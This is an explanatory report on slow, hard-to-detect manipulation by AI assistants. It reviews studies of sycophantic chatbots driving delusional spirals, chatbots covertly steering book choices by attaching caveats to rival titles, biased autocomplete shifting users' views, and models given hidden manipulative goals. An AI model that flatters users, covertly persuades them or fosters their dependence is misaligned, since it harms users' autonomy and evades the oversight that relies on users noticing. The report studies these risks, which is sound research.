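# Slow, Diffuse Manipulation by AI Systems and Why Wide Use May Not Reveal It

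## What slow manipulation is and why wide use was expected to expose it

Slow manipulation is influence that builds up in small amounts over weeks or months of conversations with an AI assistant, none of which looks harmful on its own. AI assistants are programs that answer questions, give advice and chat in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. People consult them about homework, tax forms, illness, politics and quarrels at home, and many use them every day.

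Slow manipulation comes in three overlapping forms. Belief drift is a gradual change in a person's beliefs or values through repeated use of an AI system, which no single conversation accounts for. For example, someone who asks an assistant about the news each morning might think much worse of trade unions after a year, though no answer ever argued against them. Gradual dependence is a growing need for an AI system, or a growing preference for it over other people or one's own judgement. A woman who used to ring her sister after a bad day might start typing to the assistant when her sister is busy, and later stop trying her sister first. Subtle steering is influence in a consistent direction that the user does not notice, whether or not anyone intended it. An assistant steers users if it puts one brand of kettle at the top of its lists slightly more often than the reviews justify, even if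 it does so because of an accident in its training data.

These differences matter for measurement. If an assistant steers many users the same way, the effect should show up in an average, but drift may not. Language models tend to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic assistant could move a left-wing user further left and a right-wing user further right, leaving the average unchanged.

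All three forms can add up to diffuse harm, which is spread so thinly over many people that no individual case stands out. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives this as one reason to measure small effects, since a low level of harm to each person may be a large harm to a society.

### Manipulation, persuasion and intent

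Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons, and from coercion, which leaves a person no real choice, but they disagree about what lies in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts under three ideas: influence that bypasses the target's reasoning, often because it stays hidden; trickery, which leaves the target with a false belief or a misplaced emotion; and pressure that falls short of coercion. None of these ideas covers every case. People who are nagged or guilt-tripped usually know what is happening, so manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, and a con can work without pressure. Plenty of non-rational influence isn't manipulation. For example, few people object when a man wears his one good suit to a job interview, though he hopes to make an impression that the suit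 does nothing to justify.

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation in a way that experimenters can use. They count any influence aimed at changing beliefs or behaviour as persuasion, and call it manipulation when it bypasses or weakens the target's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. An assistant that uses correct figures to talk someone out of a bad investment has not manipulated them, however much their view changes. They also separate process harm from outcome harm. An attempt to bypass someone's judgement wrongs that person even if it fails, while outcome harm occurs only if the person changes for the worse. Slow influence fits this scheme badly because the outcome may be large while the process is nearly invisible, since each reply, read alone, is a fair but slightly slanted answer.

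Their definition also includes the word "deliberately", which starts the argument about intent. Much drift would be a by-product of how developers train their models. People rate the model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they rated highly. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree, even if nobody at the company wants it to.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its score in training. A program that recommends videos has no incentive to change the viewer if its score depends only on the next click. If its score is total viewing over many months, it can score higher by shifting the viewer's tastes towards whatever keeps people watching. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, since the system may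 have had too little data or training to learn it. Carroll and colleagues therefore reserve "intent" for systems that can be understood as planning how their behaviour serves an objective, and they admit that researchers have no agreed test for this. One proposed definition, borrowed from criminal law, requires among other things that the system foresee the result, but whatever a language model foresees is hidden in its internal workings.

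Some philosophers doubt that manipulation requires a clear intention, even in humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Marcia Baron's view that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it. It also gives Kate Manne's example of Joan, whose extravagant gifts to neglectful relatives make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this. For software, one could drop the requirement of intent, use "manipulation" in a looser sense, or blame a designer who took too little care. One could also keep the requirement and conclude that an algorithm never manipulates anybody.

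European law mostly avoids the problem of intent. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques that have the "objective or effect" of materially distorting behaviour, so the ban can apply where nobody meant to manipulate, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. Incidental effects are exempt if the company took suitable precautions. This reading relies on European Commission guidelines that don't bind the courts. Criminal law is less flexible. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper on chatbots, points out that an AI has no guilty mind and would generally fail the test for one, though a court could still consider the designer's intention.

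Whether anyone planned the change makes little difference to the person whose views have drifted. Intent matters more to an investigator, because a deliberate campaign may leave memos and written instructions to the model, while a by-product of training leaves no such records. This is a good reason to define the three forms by what happens to the user.

### The case for releasing widely

Wide deployment means releasing a model to the general public. The alternative, restricted access, means releasing it only to selected organisations or users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. There is good reason to expect wide deployment to reveal harms. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. A developer who tries 1,000 conversations before launch has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. Ten million conversations with the public will contain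 about a hundred instances, and some of those users will complain.

The public also uses a model in situations that no tester thought of, and outsiders such as journalists and academics can probe a public model without asking permission. Complaints can also lead to quick changes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users objected to its flattery. Sceptics of wide release should also accept one argument specific to slow influence. Pre-launch tests don't last for years, so people can have years of exposure to a model only if it has been released to them.

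OpenAI has built a policy on this reasoning, called iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, learns from its use, and applies the lessons to the next. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and described releasing systems gradually to more and more people. Its fullest defence of the policy, *How we think about safety and alignment* (early 2025), rests on the view that AI progress is continuous, so that each system is practice for the next and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If very powerful AI instead arrived in one jump, the company argues, the only useful preparation would be to rehearse for the jump and treat present systems with exaggerated caution, as it did when it held back its early model GPT-2.

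The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, still holds this view. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says the old worry about GPT-2 was misplaced and calls iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI has figured out. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report on his appearance at the DealBook Summit in November 2026, he described contact with reality as the only known way to make the technology safe.

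Altman says that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy. In its 2025 post, OpenAI allowed for limiting some systems to trusted users. In September 2026, Altman said that the company had been slowing later models to leave time for safety work, according to The Tribune's *Balancing capabilities and safeguards crucial for next-gen AI models, says Sam Altman*. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that OpenAI has brought in outside researchers to evaluate its models.

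OpenAI has also acknowledged slow harms. The 2025 post lists, among possible failures, AI that influences people to do things they otherwise wouldn't, and shifts in a society's dominant values and norms. Altman writes of avoiding "corrosive societal effects". But the company doesn't explain in any of these statements how everyday use would reveal a gradual shift in values. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the 2025 post tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Slow influence could hardly ever meet that standard, because it isn't immediate and the evidence for it tends to be statistical and to arrive late.

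### Four steps to discovery

Ordinary use exposes a harm only if the user notices a change, connects it with the AI, and reports it, and someone compares the user with people who did not use the system. Some harms are more likely than others to meet these four conditions, as two imaginary cases show. In one, an assistant tells a man to double the dose of his heart medicine, and he is in hospital that night. In the other, the newsreader described earlier comes to think less of trade unions over a year.

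The man in hospital has no trouble noticing that he was harmed. But if the newsreader's support for unions, on a scale from 0 to 100, falls by two points over 200 days, it changes by only a hundredth of a point a day, which is too little to notice. A changed opinion also feels like having learned something rather than like an injury. Asking people outright only partly solves this. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may misunderstand what the system does, and that the question itself can nudge them towards saying yes. Dependence is probably easier to notice than drift, since people can count the hours they spend with the system, but it is also easy to mistake for convenience.

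Attributing a change to an AI requires showing that AI use caused it and which model or version was responsible. In the medical case, the man's chat history shows the bad advice a few hours before the ambulance came. In the newsreader's case, an election, a new job and a rail strike that year could also have contributed to the change, and the developer may have replaced the model more than once. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes. Carroll and colleagues stress that people change without any manipulation, often for the better, so the proper baseline is how a person would have changed anyway.

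Someone then has to report the problem. The hospital case would be easy to report, with a screenshot as evidence. The newsreader has no such evidence, because every reply was acceptable and a thumbs-down button rates only one reply. Dependence is even less likely to be reported, because a user who has come to rely on an assistant may be delighted with it, and a developer who counts ratings and return visits will record the problem as a success.

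Wide use helps expose slow manipulation, up to a point. Suppose an AI assistant gradually changes a million people, one in ten of them notices, one in ten of those suspects the assistant, and one in a hundred of those writes to the company. With these invented proportions, the company gets a hundred letters. But it also gets letters from people who changed for other reasons and mistakenly blame the AI, and nobody can tell the two kinds apart by reading them.

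The remaining way to detect harm is to compare people who use the system with people who don't. The overdose case barely needs this comparison, because the advice, the act and the injury are visibly linked, and one case is close to proof. For a slow harm, only comparison can separate the assistant's effect from everything else that happened that year. Wide deployment makes this harder, because fewer people remain who don't use the system, and those few are less like everyone else. Outsiders can question a public model, but they can't see what happened to its users. Carroll and colleagues, writing mainly about recommendation systems, note that companies seldom let researchers monitor a live product when the findings might embarrass them. Enforcing the AI Act's ban faces the same obstacle, because the ban requires significant harm and, on the Commission's reading, a plausible causal link to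 the technique.

A well-designed study that compares users with non-users can go directly to the last step, because it doesn't depend on any user having noticed or reported anything.

### Comparison groups and effect sizes

Researchers use a comparison group, made up of people who did not get the thing under study, to see what would have happened without it. The two groups have to be similar to begin with. If lonely people turn to chatbots more, heavy users will be lonelier than light users even if chatbots do nothing to them. A randomised trial deals with this by assigning people to conditions by chance, so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the conditions.

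A study's result also depends on what the comparison group does. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. People rated a belief from 0 to 100, then either discussed the topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, or turned over information cards, and then gave their final view. The cards were also one-sided, so the difference between the groups measures only what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, which is less than the whole effect of one-sided information.

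Researchers often state the size of an effect in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how much people differ on a scale. If the SD is 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, an effect of 0.1 SD is two points, the same as the newsreader's drift. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle to about the 54th percentile. Effects of this size are hard to detect. With 100 people in each group, the averages will differ by at least 0.14 SD by chance alone about a third of the time. For the conventional 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1 SD, a simple trial needs roughly 1,600 people per group.

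A small shift in a population's views has a proportionally larger effect at the extremes than in the middle. If everyone moves 0.1 standard deviations in the same direction, the share of people more than two standard deviations out on that side rises from about 2.3% to 2.9%. In a country of 50 million adults, that is around 300,000 more people with extreme views, and interviewing any one of them would not show whether an AI assistant was the reason.

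## Theory: when small influences add up and when they fade

Whether an AI assistant can move anyone by even 0.1 standard deviations depends on what happens to each small push after the conversation ends. If the pushes fade quickly, a year of use changes a person little more than a couple of months would. If they last, pushes too small for any experiment to detect can add up to a large change.

Suppose each week of use pushes a belief by the same amount, e, and a share r of the existing shift survives to the next week. The shift is e after one week and e + re after two, because re remains from the first week and the assistant adds another e. After n weeks, the total is e(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = e(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r). If r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the shift approaches but never exceeds e/(1 − r), the level at which the amount that fades each week equals the amount the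 assistant adds.

Retention is the share of a change in attitude that remains after a given time, and researchers usually measure it at about a month. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that, in one set of political experiments, roughly a third of the effect remained by then in the United States and half in Britain. If a third remains after 30 days, r is about 0.77 and the ceiling is about 4.4 weekly pushes. If half remains, r is about 0.85 and the ceiling is about 6.7. The table gives the size of the shift, measured in weekly pushes.

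| Share left after a month | r | After 8 weeks | After a year | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third | 0.77 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Half | 0.85 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Four-fifths | 0.95 | 6.7 | 18.4 | 19.7 |
| All | 1 | 8 | 52 | None |

The shift in the bottom row is only about twice the shift in the top row after eight weeks, but twelve times as large after a year. We can therefore learn a good deal about the size of the push from a two-month trial, but much less about its long-term effect. For example, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a shift of 0.034 SD. That shift would level off at about 0.05 SD if half of a shift survives each month, but would reach 0.22 SD in a year if nothing fades.

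The newsreader's two-point drift in 200 days requires a push of only 0.07 points a week if nothing fades. If half of the accumulated effect fades each month, the push must be about 0.3 points a week. In that case, the newsreader would stop changing after a few months and would drift back after giving up the assistant.

The formula assumes that everything fades at one steady rate, which could be badly wrong. Half of each push might vanish within days while the other half stays for good. A follow-up at one month would find half the effect left, just as it would with steady fading, but the shift after a year would equal at least 26 weekly pushes instead of 6.7. Only a study with several follow-ups, including late ones, could distinguish these cases. The formula may also overestimate the shift because it keeps e constant. An assistant that argues for the same thing every week will run out of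 new arguments, and the users most open to them will already have been persuaded.

### What could make the pushes larger or longer-lasting

Repetition probably does both. People tend to rate a familiar statement as truer than a new one, although most of the increase comes the second time they hear it. A weekly reminder might also keep an old shift from fading, which would raise r. Retention measured after a single conversation doesn't include this effect, because the participants got no reminders.

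An assistant that remembers its users could tailor its arguments to them, but the evidence that tailoring works is weak so far. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed politics with 19 language models. Including more facts made the models more persuasive, while tailoring answers to people's attitudes and demographics had little effect. Argyle (2025) likewise found that neither microtargeted messages nor interaction with an AI persuaded people much more than one generic message. But a year of remembered conversations contains far more information about someone than their age and party, so memory could still matter, perhaps mostly because it lets an assistant return to the same theme.

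Trust may matter more, because people who trust an assistant use it more, and each extra conversation adds to its weekly influence. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that the main limit on persuasion is the personal time it takes. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, so an assistant of ordinary persuasive skill could have a large effect on someone who talks to it for hours. The essay concedes that good data on friends' influence are hard to get.

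*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), a modelling study, describes a "trust trap", in which an assistant that stays closely aligned with its user earns trust, gets more use and so gains influence. Because the assistant has learned the user's past preferences, its influence keeps the user from moving away from them. This harm is hard to detect by looking for drift, since it consists of the user not changing when they otherwise would have.

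People also act on what they believe. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) gives the example of someone who starts by exploring arguments with an AI and ends up sharing AI-supported political claims in public without checking them. Once people have argued for a view in front of their friends, it is somewhat embarrassing to back down, and they may find new friends who agree with them. Either effect would raise r without further influence from the assistant.

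In several of these mechanisms, the strength of the influence depends on how far the belief has already moved. For example, a sycophantic assistant agrees more strongly as its user becomes more emphatic, and the user may mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) includes this double-counting in its model.

To include this feedback in the formula, suppose the assistant adds another b points each week for every point the belief has already shifted. The share carried forward then becomes r + b, and the ceiling becomes e/(1 − r − b). If r is 0.85, a feedback of 0.1 triples the ceiling from 6.7 weekly pushes to 20, and a feedback of 0.15 removes the ceiling, so the shift keeps growing.

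*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) finds a similar threshold in a more elaborate model. The user's belief tends to return to a resting point, while flattery pushes it further in whichever direction the user already leans. The strength of the flattery is the product of how much the assistant echoes the user and how much the user enjoys it, so flattery has no effect on a user who is indifferent to it. Below the threshold, the belief settles back, but above it the middle position becomes unstable and the user ends up firmly on one side or the other, often because of a slight initial lean. Outside evidence can still bring the user back if it outweighs the feedback. The model shows that a threshold could exist, but Ghosh and colleagues don't fit it to any data, so it can't show how many real users are above it.

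In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used real conversations to fit a model in which influences add up and fade, though over messages rather than weeks. They collected 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people who had become delusional while using chatbots, and had a language model label each message that endorsed a delusion. In their model, each such message raises the odds of another, and this effect then fades.

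The direct influence of a chatbot's message on the user halved in less than one user turn. But new delusional messages kept arriving before the effect of earlier ones had worn off, so the total influence tended to stay high for about nine of the user's messages. The chatbots' tendency to stay consistent with what they had already written did more than anything else to keep the delusions going.

A model in which the chatbot influenced the user fitted much better than one in which it only echoed them. This supports a feedback loop but doesn't prove causation, because something outside the chat could have influenced both the user and the chatbot. The 19 people studied had severe episodes, and most came from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, so they aren't representative of ordinary users. The half-life was also counted in messages, so it doesn't show how much of the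 influence remains the following week.

### A chatbot that misleads with true facts

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which a truthful assistant can lead a careful person astray. The person is an ideal Bayesian, an imaginary reasoner who adjusts her confidence exactly as probability theory requires, given what she assumes about her source. In one example, she is wondering whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Suppose they are safe, and she starts out undecided, at 50%.

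Each round of conversation has four steps. First, the user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% sure vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then privately looks up two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way. For example, one might be a study that finds no link with autism, and the other a report of a child's severe allergic reaction. Next, the chatbot picks one fact to report. In some rounds it picks at random, and in the rest it flatters her by picking the fact that best supports the opinion she has just stated. Finally, she updates her belief. Her only mistake is to assume that the chatbot always picks at random.

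With these numbers, each fact that suggests danger multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, and each fact that suggests safety divides them by 1.5. To become 99% sure of the falsehood, she must hear twelve more facts for it than against it. With an impartial chatbot, fewer than 1% of users would reach that point by chance.

Now suppose the chatbot flatters her in every round but reports only true facts. When she says vaccines are dangerous, it reports a fact that points to danger unless both of the day's facts point to safety, so she hears one 64% of the time. When she says they are safe, it reports a fact that points to danger only if both facts do, which happens 16% of the time. While she is undecided, these rates average 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot.

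But once she is about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous, more than half of the facts she hears support the falsehood, although every one of them is true. Hearing three more facts for danger than for safety early on is enough to pass this threshold, since it takes her from 50% to 77%. If the conversation could go on indefinitely, about 15% of users would end up 99% sure of the falsehood. For a chatbot that flatters in only half of its replies, the threshold is higher, at about 92%.

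Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of sycophancy. When the chatbot could invent facts, the share of users who reached 99% confidence in the falsehood rose with sycophancy, up to half when every reply was sycophantic. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered this share, but it stayed above the share for an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. As a rough guide to real systems, they cite tests that found sycophancy in 50% to 70% of leading models' responses, though those tests date from 2025.

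In the next version, the user knew that the chatbot might flatter her, and she estimated how often it did so as the conversation went on. Far fewer users became certain of the falsehood, but some still did. When the chatbot could invent facts, the risk was greatest at moderate levels of sycophancy, because constant flattery is easier to detect. When it could only select true facts, the risk kept rising with sycophancy, and was clearly above the impartial baseline once a fifth of replies were sycophantic. Selected truths misled these users more often than invented facts did, probably because selection is harder to detect. This kind of manipulation is hard to discover, since a user who looks for falsehoods won't find any.

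Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In their model, the chatbot produces examples that fit the user's hypothesis, and the user treats them as new evidence. Each user grows more certain of their own hypothesis, but the average belief in each hypothesis across many users does not change.

An experiment also tested the idea on 557 people, who had to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, with 2-4-6 as the first example. The rule was that all three numbers were even. When the chatbot offered random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% of people discovered it. Only 5.9% of those using the ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot did, and that group's confidence rose about as much as that of people whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. The median participant finished in under six minutes,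 so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not show that it works over months.

### Why the influence may fade anyway

Unlike real people, the ideal Bayesian never forgets a fact and hears facts only from the chatbot. In the simple formula, this means r is 1. Because the model leaves out forgetting, it can't show that influence outlasts it.

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper bound on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. She may reason as well as anyone could, but an ordinary forgetful person who also hears from friends could resist better. Suppose the ideal user hears one impartial fact from elsewhere for every fact from a truthful chatbot that always flatters. The tipping point then rises from 71% to about 92%. With two outside facts for each of the chatbot's, there is no tipping point, and she comes to believe the truth in the long run.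 This protection depends on the outside facts being impartial. Friends who already share her fears would provide much less of it.

Sceptics can also point out that people are hard to change outside a laboratory. Simon argues that persuading someone in a paid experiment is easy, and that the main obstacles are getting people's attention and shifting views they already hold. The difficulty of getting attention is a good reason to doubt fears of automated political campaigns. It matters less for an assistant that people choose to consult every day, although most of those conversations are about things like recipes and spreadsheets, which give the assistant few opportunities to promote political views.

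Tadepalli (2026) makes a broader argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*: AI systems now beat expert human persuaders in experiments, and if this skill carried over to ordinary life, someone should have seen the results by now, but there is no evidence of them. This argument is fairly strong against dramatic persuasion campaigns but much weaker against slow influence, because slow influence is hard to see.

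There is also some direct evidence against simple reinforcement. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which an AI tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's political views. The AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could make them more confident. If that holds generally, a flattering assistant has less power to harden political opinions than the Bayesian models imply. This finding is in tension with Batista and Griffiths' result, where confidence did rise, perhaps because people have no settled opinion about a number puzzle but have already heard most of the arguments for their own politics.

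The least certain part of the sceptical case is discounting, the idea that people might learn to take a biased assistant less seriously. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation gave some protection. But UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes a study of 2,500 people who wrote about issues such as the death penalty with help from a biased AI. They moved towards the AI's position, and warning them made no difference.

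In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory didn't detectably weaken its effect either. This is less worrying than it sounds because the AI relied on evidence, and following good evidence despite a warning isn't a mistake. Flattery may be harder to discount than open argument. Batista and Griffiths cite earlier work in which people rated sycophantic models as less biased than other models, so the users with the most reason to be suspicious may have been the least suspicious.

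### The assumption that decides the matter

Both sides could accept the formula. They disagree about whether the forces that pull a belief back stay strong while the person keeps using the assistant, that is, whether r + b stays well below 1.

If someone argues about the news with colleagues at lunch, those arguments probably pull their beliefs back, so a small push from an AI assistant would level off within a few months, well before it amounted to much. Someone who has stopped arguing with colleagues, because the assistant is quicker and more agreeable, has lost part of that pull. Gradual dependence then feeds belief drift, since each hour that moves from other people to the assistant adds to the push and removes some of the correction. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a reply to those who expect the truth to win out, argues that AIs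 will influence both how people think and what information reaches them, and that highlighting some evidence while ignoring the rest may be enough to persuade people without any explicit lies.

For most people and most political opinions, the sceptics are probably right for now, because people still hear about politics from many sources. The threshold models suggest that exceptions could be few but severe. If one user in a thousand is above the threshold, those users' beliefs could keep shifting while the average hardly moves, and an experiment with a few thousand participants would include only a handful of them.

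Retention a month after a single conversation doesn't settle the question, because the participants still had all their usual sources of information. A better test would randomly assign regular users to stop or continue, measure their beliefs several times over at least a year, and record how much they talked to other people.

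## Short experiments: influence that people do not notice

Most experiments on AI influence last only minutes, so they can't track how the influence fades. They can measure how large it is, and researchers can ask people immediately afterwards whether they noticed anything. The answers matter for wide deployment because someone who hasn't noticed the influence after ten minutes is unlikely to report it a year later.

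### Steering readers towards a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, expecting to receive it. For each search, the system secretly marked a random fifth of the results as sponsored, so someone under no influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

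Some people used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The mildest version of the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The open persuasion version had instructions to talk people into choosing sponsored books, though users weren't told this. The labelled version had the same instructions, but users saw a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" tag on each promoted book. The concealed persuasion version had instructions to persuade users without letting them notice.

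Afterwards, people said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. The detection rate in the table is the average share of the books each person named that were actually sponsored, counting people who saw no bias as zero. People could also swap their book for a dollar, and they made that choice again after the researchers revealed the sponsorship.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection rate | Change in share keeping the book after the reveal |
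|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot, open persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot, persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

A good position in the list made little difference. Most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote, and the five models didn't differ significantly in how well they promoted the sponsored books. They praised those books lavishly, but the best predictor of success was attaching caveats to the other books. The next best predictor was describing the other books briefly and flatly. The models chose these tactics themselves, so these are only correlations. But they suggest why so few people noticed, since a dull description of a rival book gives a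 reader nothing to object to.

Concealing the persuasion roughly halved its effect. Open persuasion raised the share of sponsored choices 41 points above chance, and concealed persuasion raised it 21 points. Concealment also reduced the share of people who noticed any bias from 22.3% to 14.6%. Some of those reports were probably false alarms, because the published figures imply that roughly one person in ten also reported bias when the system only put sponsored books first, and those people mostly named the wrong books. Concealed persuasion therefore doubled the share of sponsored choices while the number of suspicious users stayed close to its usual level. A company that relied on complaints could easily miss this influence. A slant that arises by accident in training would probably look more like concealed persuasion than open persuasion.

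The researchers ran the labelled and concealed versions about two weeks after the others, with new participants, so the comparison with open persuasion isn't strictly randomised. This seems unlikely to explain the 20-point gap.

Between 30% and 39% of people kept their book when first offered the dollar, with no significant difference between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created real conviction. A simpler explanation is that the catalogue came from lists of readers' favourites, so a steered reader often got a book about as good as the one they would have picked themselves. After the reveal, the share keeping the book fell by about five points in the persuasion versions, or around one in seven of those who had kept it. Most people stuck with their choice, which makes sense for a novel, but they might respond differently when the stakes are higher, as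 with a mortgage.

### Slants that nobody asked for

In the bookshop, someone had instructed the AI to persuade. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested for influence without such an instruction. In the study, 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some people read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, whose only assigned role was to write as a historian and teacher. Two more groups read GPT-4o summaries with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All the summaries were factually accurate.

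The participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Wikipedia readers averaged 3.47 and readers of the default AI summaries averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. Readers of the deliberately liberal summaries averaged 3.67, so the unintended slant of the default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberate one.

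A difference of a tenth of a point is far too small for a reader to notice and hard for researchers to measure. With fewer than 500 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate. The effect wasn't significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, though these subgroups were even smaller. Wikipedia's editors also choose what to emphasize, so the experiment shows a difference between two sources but not which of them leans. But Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's default summaries of many similar events had a liberal framing, which makes it more likely that the model caused at least part of the difference.

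Other AI summaries may shift readers in other directions. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compares news articles with AI browsers' summaries of them. For articles on Israel and the Middle East, the browsers moved 45% of left-leaning articles towards neutral but only 33% of right-leaning ones, so coverage as a whole shifted right. Articles about guns showed a similar pattern. The study examined texts, so it can't show whether readers changed their minds. But if summaries lean right on some topics and left on others, a survey that asks people only whether they are liberal or conservative could miss both effects.

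Accidental slants can affect purchases too. *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, from UC San Diego, found that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself, because the summaries made the reviews sound more positive.

### Writing with a biased assistant

The participants in those experiments read what an AI had written, whereas with autocomplete the AI's words become part of the user's own text. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two groups had an assistant, based on OpenAI's early model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. Hidden instructions made it argue to one group that social media was good for society and to the other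 that it was bad. A control group wrote without the assistant.

People with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. Even so, in a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The shift was about 0.2 standard deviations for either assistant.

Only 10% of people noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it argued for their own view, compared with 30% when it argued against it. This makes it harder to rely on users to report sycophancy, because people are less likely to notice a slant they already share.

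Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought before it, because they worried that people asked beforehand would stick to their answers. These recalled opinions also differed between the groups, by 0.14 standard deviations. Participants seem to have misremembered their old opinions as closer to their new ones. If this happens in ordinary life, a person whose beliefs have drifted over a year may look back and see no change.

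In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers published a follow-up, the study mentioned earlier in which people wrote about issues such as the death penalty. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. In one, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing and moved less. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions.

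In the other experiment, the researchers measured opinions weeks before the task, which fixes the main weakness of the 2023 study. People with the biased assistant moved away from their earlier answers, while the control group didn't. Most people with the biased assistant denied that it had influenced them. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who got AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

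The researchers don't know why writing with an assistant has this effect. People may infer what they think from what they have just written, or change their opinion to match it. Either would make the influence hard to trace, even for someone who realised their view had changed, because they would remember making the argument themselves.

### Does more manipulation mean more influence?

The writing assistants argued for a position but were not told to play on people's feelings. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether manipulative tactics make an AI more effective. They gave Gemini a hidden goal in two versions of the experiment. In one, they told it to pursue the goal with tactics such as fear, guilt and false urgency. In the other, they told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone.

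The topics were public policy, investments and food supplements. After the conversation, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition, donating part of their bonus to a campaign, or staking extra money on the investment plan they had just made. The petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious, which the researchers revealed at the end.

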